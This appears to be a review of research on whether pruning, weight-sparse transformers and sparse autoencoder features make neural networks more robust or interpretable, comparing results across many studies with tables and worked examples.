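Some connections make a network's predictions worse, so deleting them could help. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) found such connections in a one-layer model. The strongest direct link from the word fragment "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the link can only worsen predictions on that text. But helpful and harmful links came in all sizes, so size alone wouldn't identify the harmful ones. Each link is also a product of several weight matrices, so ordinary pruning can't delete it separately.

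Magnitude pruning can also remove the wrong weight. In the example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the best linear predictor at $\sigma^2=10$ gives the target's cause a much smaller weight than the target's effect, so pruning the smaller weight removes the cause. After refitting, the mean squared error on the training distribution rises by only about 5%, but the predictor now depends entirely on the effect, which may not predict the target reliably under other distributions.

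### Evidence that pruning makes networks brittle

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) applied gradual magnitude pruning to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, while training it on ImageNet photographs. They then tested the pruned network on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the test images. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

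| Test images | Unpruned | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Changed brightness | 69.5 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 37.9 | 25.3 |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize relative losses, which reach 40% for impulse noise. In percentage points, the damage is much more concentrated on noise. At 90% sparsity, the network lost 4.1 points on clean images, between 4.0 and 6.0 points on nine of the twelve corruptions for which they list results, and 12.6 to 16.9 points on the other three, which are all kinds of noise. Less accurate networks usually do worse under shift anyway, so only the noise results are strong evidence that pruning itself makes networks more brittle.

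Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that pruning affects, by comparing the most common prediction of 30 pruned networks with that of 30 unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity, the two predictions differed on about 10% of the ImageNet test images. Unpruned networks also did poorly on these images, classifying about 40% of them correctly, against 77% of all test images. Volunteers who examined a sample judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues infer that much of a network's spare capacity is used for unusual inputs. But visibly corrupted photographs were no more common among the affected images than among the others, so this finding doesn't directly explain the accuracy losses on noisy images.

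In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured the share of weights they could delete before accuracy fell more than half a percentage point below the unpruned network's. They deleted the weights with the smallest magnitudes in rounds and retrained the network fully after each round. The first three networks below classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the last classifies ImageNet.

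| Network | Removable share, clean images | Removable share, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% |

These are averages over many corruptions, and even the smallest network could lose two thirds of its weights with little harm by this measure. For Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, however, the share of ResNet20's weights that could be removed was close to zero. Training on some corruptions restored much of the removable share for others. But the training and test corruptions came from the same four families, so this doesn't show that such training would help with an unforeseen shift.

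Liebenwein and colleagues also found that pruned networks rely on much the same evidence as the networks they came from. Pruned versions of a ResNet20 could make confident predictions from only the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the unpruned network, but a separately trained network could not. This kind of pruning therefore seems to preserve the cues a network already uses, whether or not they are reliable.

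### Pruning that improved accuracy on corrupted images

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that such losses come from unsuitable pruning methods and from starting networks that are too small. They applied six pruning methods to five networks at sparsities from 50% to 95% and trained each combination five times on CIFAR-10. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains 15 kinds of corruption.

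The traditional methods again lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. Both rewinding methods moderately improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images. The two initialization methods produced larger gains on corrupted images, even where accuracy on clean images fell slightly. At high sparsity, these gains were greater for larger starting networks.

The best accuracies in the study are weaker evidence about the effect of sparsity. A WideResNet pruned to 96% sparsity reached 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, more than two points above an unpruned ResNeXt-29, but the two networks have different architectures, and the WideResNet was larger before pruning. An ensemble of six pruned networks reached 92.75%, but ensembles tend to improve robustness whether or not their members are sparse.

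### Method, size and type of corruption

The choice of pruning method explains most of the conflict with Hooker and colleagues, whose gradual magnitude pruning also did harm in the later study. It doesn't explain the results of *Lost in Pruning*, which used a procedure very similar to learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest network size as the explanation, since that procedure did more harm in smaller networks. ResNet20 and WRN16-8 fit this explanation, but VGG16 fits it less well because it tolerated as much pruning as WRN16-8 on clean images but far less on corrupted ones.

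The type of corruption matters too. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Diffenderfer's, sorted shifts by spatial frequency. A change in brightness has a low frequency because it alters whole regions of an image. Blur and pixelation have intermediate frequencies, and random noise has a high frequency because it varies from pixel to pixel. The team tested three architectures with the same groups of pruning methods.

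Whatever the pruning method, accuracy on clean images was often a good predictor of accuracy under low-frequency shifts, but not under middle- or high-frequency ones. Initialization methods made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions, sometimes so much that networks with lower accuracy on clean images did better on noisy ones. Initialization methods therefore helped on the same corruptions where traditional pruning did the most damage, and a benchmark's average depends heavily on how much noise it contains.

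Noise poorly represents most real-world changes in images. CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, differs from CIFAR-10 mainly at low frequencies. For low-frequency changes, accuracy on familiar images remained a good predictor of accuracy on the changed images, which suggests that pruning added little robustness beyond what that accuracy would predict.

Even the favourable results don't isolate the effect of having fewer connections. Each round of rewinding adds a training run, so a network that reaches 95% sparsity through learning-rate rewinding has trained for fourteen or fifteen times as long as the unpruned network. Longer training is less likely to explain the gains from resetting the weights, because each round discards their trained values. With initialization methods, the benefit could come from leaving the weights random rather than from deleting most of them.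 Diffenderfer and colleagues leave open why only some methods work, and none of the network properties that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured consistently explained robustness.

All these networks are small by current standards. For large language models, *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that pruned models perform well on tasks that don't require generating text but often fail on those that do. The paper traces the difference mainly to changes in the models' output probabilities. Because the task changes rather than the input data, this isn't evidence about distribution shift. But it does support the warning in *Lost in Pruning* that a pruned network's score on one test may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

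### Transformers with few non-zero weights

Pruning usually aims to reduce the compute a network needs while keeping its behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead aimed for language models whose computations people can follow, and accepted the need for much more compute. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum comment, describes zeroing weights as a straightforward way to ensure that a model's parts interact sparsely.

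The models learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of non-zero weights falls during training from 100% to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. The number of zero weights is fixed at each stage, but which weights are zero can change, because a later update can make a zeroed weight large enough to keep. The procedure also imposes milder sparsity on activations, leaving about one in four non-zero.

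Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that can perform the task when every other unit is frozen at its average activation. They compared a sparse and a dense model with similar losses on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of the dense model's. Freezing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed them.

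The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one.

Comparing models at equal loss leaves out computation, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar capability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

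Extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models would avoid much of this overhead. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) obtains sparse circuit units from an existing dense model without training a separate sparse one.

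### The same mistake in sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict an error on unfamiliar input. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the average for one bracket among 10, so the model can mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

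As this account predicts, the model failed to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment could also make it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar capability made the same error on long lists. Sparse connections made the flawed rule visible but did not lead the model to learn a better one.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other contexts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a weight matters across all of a model's usual text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python tests that might pick out those places. One test checks whether the current word is "import"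 or "from".

Each description is scored by restoring the weight only where the description is true, and then only where it is false. For a good description, the first step recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of all positions, since one that is always true would recover the full effect without explaining anything. The strictest measure counts a weight only if its description works reliably on ten further samples of text.

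| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, mixed text | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. Among weights with a large effect on the model's loss, the share with a working description was as high as 20–30% in the sparse models and 0–3% in the dense ones. The dense figure is based on few weights, because hardly any single weight in a dense model has a large effect. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

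Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state that they did not test whether the descriptions remain accurate under distribution shift. They report that Gao and colleagues' model had a loss of 2.34 on Python, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, but they used these figures only to check that their Python sample resembled the training data, and they give none for a comparable dense model. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues compare the task accuracy of sparse and dense transformers under shift, so the advantage they demonstrate is that sparse transformers are easier to interpret.

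### When a readable circuit misleads

A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained the sparse and dense story models and repeated the search for circuits on three language tasks. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one task only two of them did. For the task of continuing a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one, the search found a circuit of about 10 units. But it also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense version of the task, with "is" and "when" in place of "he" and "she".

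Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts whose two names differ in gender. On these prompts, a model can find the correct pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, but only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the full sparse model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must largely have used the first rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced a circuit that followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero. Someone relying on such a circuit would wrongly expect the full model to fail on these prompts.

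Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training. The search selected for small circuits with low loss on the chosen prompts, and those prompts did not distinguish the two rules. Gao and colleagues froze deleted units at their average values, but Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Freezing might have produced more faithful circuits, but they would have needed around 100 units even to match a pronoun to a name.

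## Sparse features as inputs to classifiers

Training a language model with few connections takes far more computation than training an ordinary one, so researchers more often look for sparse structure in the activations of existing models. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A classifier can then use these features instead of the raw activations. If each feature tracks one property of the input, a classifier restricted to a few relevant features should have fewer spurious correlations to rely on.

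### More features than dimensions

SAEs are a response to superposition, in which a network's activations encode more features than they have dimensions. Under the usual assumption that features combine linearly, the activation vector is

$$h=Wz,$$

where $z$ lists the strength of every feature and each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. When $z$ has more entries than $h$, infinitely many lists of features produce the same activation. Knowing that only a few features are active at once can single out the right list.

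Recovering the features then generally takes a nonlinear method. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the example of a million possible features with 100 active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough only for the nonlinear method.

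An SAE is a small network trained on many activation vectors, without labels. In the simplest design it computes

$$\hat z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh+c),\qquad \hat h=D\hat z+b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the columns of $D$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts $E$, $c$, $D$ and $b$ to minimize the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|\hat z\|_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. This penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be, so later designs control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest features for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold.

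A sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure whether its features match real properties of the input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of the true features as a separate outcome that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee.

### Sparse probes and linear probes

A linear probe on a model's activations gives a weight to every dimension of $h$, while a sparse probe gives weights to only a few entries of $\hat z$. To build sparse probes, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, average each feature over the positive training examples and over the negative ones. They keep the features whose two averages differ most, usually 16 or 128 out of as many as a million, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. Their simplest baseline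 is a logistic regression on the raw activations with an L2 penalty.

A sparse probe can have an advantage only if the target depends on few features and the SAE has learned them. Lachapelle and colleagues built their simulation to meet both conditions, and the sparse readout needed fewer training examples. Nobody knows whether either condition holds in a real model. The probe also can't use information that the SAE failed to encode.

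### Images with noise or in a new style

Some of the largest gains from sparse features appear when some training labels are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained a small image encoder without labels and froze it. They then fitted linear classifiers either to its ordinary features or to the features of an SAE trained on those ordinary features. They also trained a second encoder whose outputs cannot be negative, which makes its features sparse without an SAE. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after they replaced some training labels with random wrong ones.

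| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

Even with 90% wrong labels, the correct label is the most common one within each class. It appears on 10% of the images, and each of the 99 wrong labels appears on about 0.9%. A classifier can therefore do well if it learns the average pattern instead of memorizing individual labels. Zhang and colleagues argue, with support from a toy model, that better separated features make memorization less likely. The test images came from the training distribution, so the gain is evidence about overfitting, not distribution shift. The gain also may not extend to language models. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half the labels in binary text datasets, and a sparse probe did no better on average than logistic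 regression.

Zhang and colleagues also tested distribution shift, training the classifiers on clean photographs and evaluating them on images with added noise and on several real-world shifts. Both kinds of sparse features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and the advantage grew as the noise got stronger. The baseline was a linear classifier on features from a ResNet-18, a much weaker encoder than current ones.

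Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used stronger encoders. They trained SAEs on the encoders' outputs for ImageNet photographs, then fitted linear classifiers to the SAE features. They tested the classifiers on four other sets of images with ImageNet classes: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), pencil drawings (ImageNet-Sketch), photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong (ImageNet-A), and paintings, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R).

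| Encoder | Classifier's input | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Raw | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| | SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | Raw | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| | SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | Raw | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| | SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues' table gives weak support for their conclusion that SAE features improve generalization out of distribution. The SAE features did better in five of the twelve comparisons under shift. Averaged over the four shifted sets, they did worse with every encoder (66.7% against 67.6% for DINOv2, 55.4% against 55.8% for CLIP, and 29.4% against 32.4% for ResNet). CLIP's 2.4-point gain on ImageNet-V2 is also close to its 2.2-point gain on ImageNet, so it is probably not a gain in effective robustness.

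DINOv2's gain of 3.6 points on ImageNet-A is harder to dismiss. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to the raw embeddings, which suggests that the extra dimensions alone did not cause the gain. But Olson and colleagues suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet first made the classes easier to fit, and that more tuning could have raised the baseline's scores. The SAEs' training images might explain the loss of almost nine points on ImageNet-R, since a dictionary learned from photographs may represent paintings poorly. If so, it is surprising that the same dictionary helped slightly with pencil sketches.

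### Sparse features as a constraint on fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with descriptions of the classes. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate on shifted images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use an SAE to limit this loss of accuracy. They use the SAE only during training, and the final classifier takes the encoder's ordinary representation as input.

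They first train an SAE on the original encoder's representations and freeze it. For each training image, let $\Delta r$ be the change in the representation since fine-tuning began, and $\Delta s$ the change in its SAE features. One penalty,

$$\|\Delta r-D\,\Delta s\|^2,$$

discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. Another penalizes any feature that is active now but was inactive for the same image in the original model. The encoder can therefore strengthen or weaken features it already used for the image, but it pays a price for adding new ones. In one example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Fine-tuning made the "pirate ship" feature stronger than the "schooner" feature without removing either.

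The comparison below includes WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and an L2 penalty, $\lambda\|\Delta r\|^2$, which discourages every change to the representation equally. The ImageNet shifts are the four sets that Olson and colleagues used. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs, and FMoW contains satellite images.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | iWildCam, shifted (F1 score) | FMoW, worst group |
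|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE penalties | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

The SAE penalties improve on ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points under the ImageNet shifts, and the L2 penalty, which doesn't use SAE features, improves on it by 5.4. Most of the benefit evidently comes from keeping the representation close to the original. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over such direct penalties marginal and emphasize that SAE penalties give control over which features change. The exception is iWildCam, where the SAE penalties beat the L2 penalty by 3.4 points. Morelli and colleagues suggest that the original model is so poor at this task that it has to change a lot, which the L2 penalty hinders. The SAE result on iWildCam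 had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs.

### Language models and changed wording

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test on language models. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and probed the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

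They asked whether sparse probes would help someone who already had five other kinds of probe. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first without sparse probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a sparse probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered average test performance. Sparse probes also gave no meaningful average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare.

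To test distribution shift, they trained probes on eight of the tasks and tested each on 300 altered examples. Three tests used another language, three changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder examples of grammar and logical entailment. The sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression trained on the raw activations.

They considered whether the sparse probes relied on spurious features or on relevant features that stopped working under the shift. To test the first explanation, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task, then dropped the less relevant ones. AUC rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than it had fallen under the shift.

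One feature gave clear evidence for the second explanation. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the team translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. A person who read the description would have had no reason to reject this feature. A classifier needs features that keep responding to the same concept, though SAE directions may still help flag unfamiliar inputs, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports.

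### Recognizing questions that have an answer

Whether a question can be answered is a more abstract property than whether a phrase is present. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 for single SAE features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They selected the best features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions. On further SQuAD questions, the best features in a late layer reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and linear probes reached 0.9. The probes' advantage on familiar data is unsurprising, since they have many more trained weights.

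On other kinds of questions, neither method was reliably better. Some SAE features matched the linear probe on IDK, a SQuAD-style dataset. They also did fairly well at recognizing whether a question concerned a real celebrity, while the linear probe did badly. The SAE features failed on yes/no questions. Both methods did well at judging whether an equation had all the values it needed, but did much worse in an earlier layer.

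The earlier layer did contain good features for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but they were different from the features that the search on SQuAD had selected. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature that works on the new data even when there is no reason to choose it based on the training data. A disentangled code has the same problem when position and hue always go together in training.

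### Harmful requests in disguise

In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they expected sparse probes to have an advantage. They reasoned that a probe with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests with text added to get around its safeguards. The shifted test set contained requests from other sources, harmful requests disguised in new ways, and harmless requests that looked dangerous.

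The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With around 20 features, sparse probes did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar requests but were clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

A further test separates the effect of using few features from the effect of the SAE itself. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat h$, which let the probes use every feature. Compared with probes on the original activations, AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 under shift. The SAE had therefore lost or distorted information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar requests, and testing only on familiar data would have almost entirely missed this.

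The comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed. While inspecting features, the researchers noticed that a question-mark feature separated the two classes, because only the harmless training set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them too.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed the experiment's implications for SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalize much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, and he saw no strong argument that they would. He thought it was more promising to let people exclude features they recognize as irrelevant. The DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested a failure to find the right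 concepts. They also acknowledged that "harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few features, and that an SAE may represent spurious patterns as cleanly as relevant ones.

The loss of AUC on the reconstruction partly supports the team's reply, because it doesn't depend on the number of features in the probe. But it reflects only what the SAE discarded. A sparse probe could still fail for the reason Marks gives even if the reconstruction were perfect.

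### Three features in two dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues controlled which features occur together, which none of these tests does. They used simulated activations whose true features they knew. In their smallest example, three features share two dimensions, and at most two are active at once. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together, while the test data contain features 1 and 3 together. The classifier must decide whether the strength of feature 1 exceeds 0.5.

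Simple numbers make the difficulty visible. Suppose the features have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so that

$$h=(z_1-z_3,\ z_2-z_3).$$

When features 1 and 2 are active, the first coordinate equals $z_1$. When features 2 and 3 are active, it equals $-z_3$, which is negative. A linear probe that thresholds the first coordinate at 0.5 is therefore right on all the training data. But when features 1 and 3 are active with $z_1=0.9$ and $z_3=0.6$, the activation is $(0.3,\,-0.6)$, and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as weak. No linear probe can be right for all three pairs. Its output doesn't depend on feature 2 only if the second coordinate has zero weight, and it then doesn't depend on feature 3 only if the first coordinate has zero weight too.

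A standard SAE's encoder can fail in the same way, although it is nonlinear. Each unit computes one linear function and replaces negative values with zero. A unit that outputs $\max(0,h_1)$ equals $z_1$ exactly on every training input but outputs 0.3 instead of 0.9 on the test input. A single unit can't compute $\max(0,\ h_1,\ h_1-h_2)$, the formula that works for all three pairs.

Sparse coding, an older method, has no trained encoder. For each new activation, it searches for the code that solves

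$$\min_{\hat z}\ \tfrac12\|h-D\hat z\|^2+\lambda\|\hat z\|_1.$$

In the example, every code that reproduces $(0.3,\,-0.6)$ has the form $(0.3+t,\ -0.6+t,\ t)$. Features can't be negative, so $t$ must be at least 0.6. The total is smallest at $t=0.6$, which gives the true code, $(0.9,\ 0,\ 0.6)$. The search never uses the fact that features 1 and 3 never appeared together in training. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version of the example, sparse coding recovered all three features up to scale. SAEs failed on the missing pair even when trained on the true feature values.

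### Encoder or dictionary

The three-feature example suggests that the encoder is responsible, but sparse coding also needs a dictionary $D$, and the true dictionary is unknown for a real model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore ran larger simulations, with 50 to 10,000 features, to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on unseen combinations, whatever the number of features. With a dictionary learned from the activations, its accuracy was 0.92 for up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more features, the learned dictionary was poor, and sparse coding was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE features gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

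The researchers then kept each trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This did not meaningfully improve recovery of the features, because many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. In a simulation with 100 features in 47 dimensions, sparse coding with a learned dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly after about 1,000 examples, while the SAE's features did worse than the linear probe however many examples it had.

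In these simulations, the main obstacle is wrong directions in the learned dictionary, rather than sparsity or the encoder. With the true dictionary, assuming sparsity makes recovery possible. A fixed encoder adds errors, but computing the code better can't make up for wrong directions. However, the simulated features are sparse and combine linearly by design, so the success of sparse coding doesn't establish that the concepts in a language model can be recovered in the same way.

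Other evidence points to the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Recovery can also depend heavily on the sparsity setting. In one synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50.

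For real models, researchers can at least check whether two training runs produce the same dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In five models whose activations vary mostly along a single direction, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second run. Among 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have no close match. The top features differ between runs because a TopK SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different sets of features, and each run finds a different set.

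Delisle and Tan addressed this part of the problem fairly simply, by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share of all dictionary features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. Features that depend on the random seed are poor candidates for properties of the model, and even those that recur may not describe anything useful.

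Sparse coding has also been tested on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text classification tasks, probes on sparse codes from a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The test data resembled the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, so the failure in their simulations has not been tested in natural text.

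### Shift, baseline and the autoencoder's training data

The studies differ in three ways that affect their results. The table groups the studies by kind of shift and compares sparse features with each study's best-matched baseline.

| Shift | Study | Baseline | SAE's training data | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but wrong labels | Zhang and colleagues | Same classifier, ordinary features | Like the test data | Better, by up to 11.5 points with an SAE |
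| Noise and real-world image shifts | Zhang and colleagues | Same classifier, ordinary features | Clean photographs | Better |
| New photographs, sketches and art | Olson and colleagues | Same classifier, raw embeddings | ImageNet photographs | Better in 5 of 12 comparisons |
| The same image shifts, during fine-tuning | Morelli and colleagues | L2 penalty | Original model's representations, no test data | Better by 0.1 points |
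| Other languages, names and harder texts | Kantamneni and colleagues | Logistic regression, raw activations | General text | Often worse |
| New kinds of question | Heindrich and colleagues | Linear probe | General text | No consistent difference |
| New sources and disguises | Smith and colleagues | Linear probe | General text, then also chats | Worse |
| New combinations, simulated | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Linear probe | Test combinations withheld | No consistent advantage |

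The choice of baseline explains more of the pattern than the kind of shift does. Zhang and colleagues and Olson and colleagues reach different results on similar image shifts, so the kind of shift can't be the whole explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues also conclude that how the baseline is built matters, but they warn that it may not account for every disagreement between studies.

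Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence on how an SAE's training data affects sparse probes, because they changed that data while keeping the task the same. Their first SAEs were trained on general text, which contains few conversations with a chat model. Further training on such conversations closed about half the gap between sparse and linear probes. Training from scratch on conversations worked about as well, and adding the probe's own training prompts made no significant difference. Unfamiliar data was therefore part of the problem, but a substantial gap remained after these changes.

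The features an SAE finds also depend on what it is trained to reconstruct. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. They then removed telltale words such as "wait" and tested whether the features could detect a model switching from one line of reasoning to another. An SAE trained to reconstruct passage averages found 66% of the cases, while two SAEs trained on single tokens found less than 5%. All three used the same language model and the same text, so the difference came from how they were trained. These figures compare SAEs only with one another, so we would need to test a linear probe on the same averaged activations to tell whether the sparse features themselves helped.

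## What readable internals reveal about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Sparse features rarely made classifiers more accurate under shift, but readable internals may still let a person predict what a model will do. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a circuit to predict their sparse transformer's errors on long nested lists.

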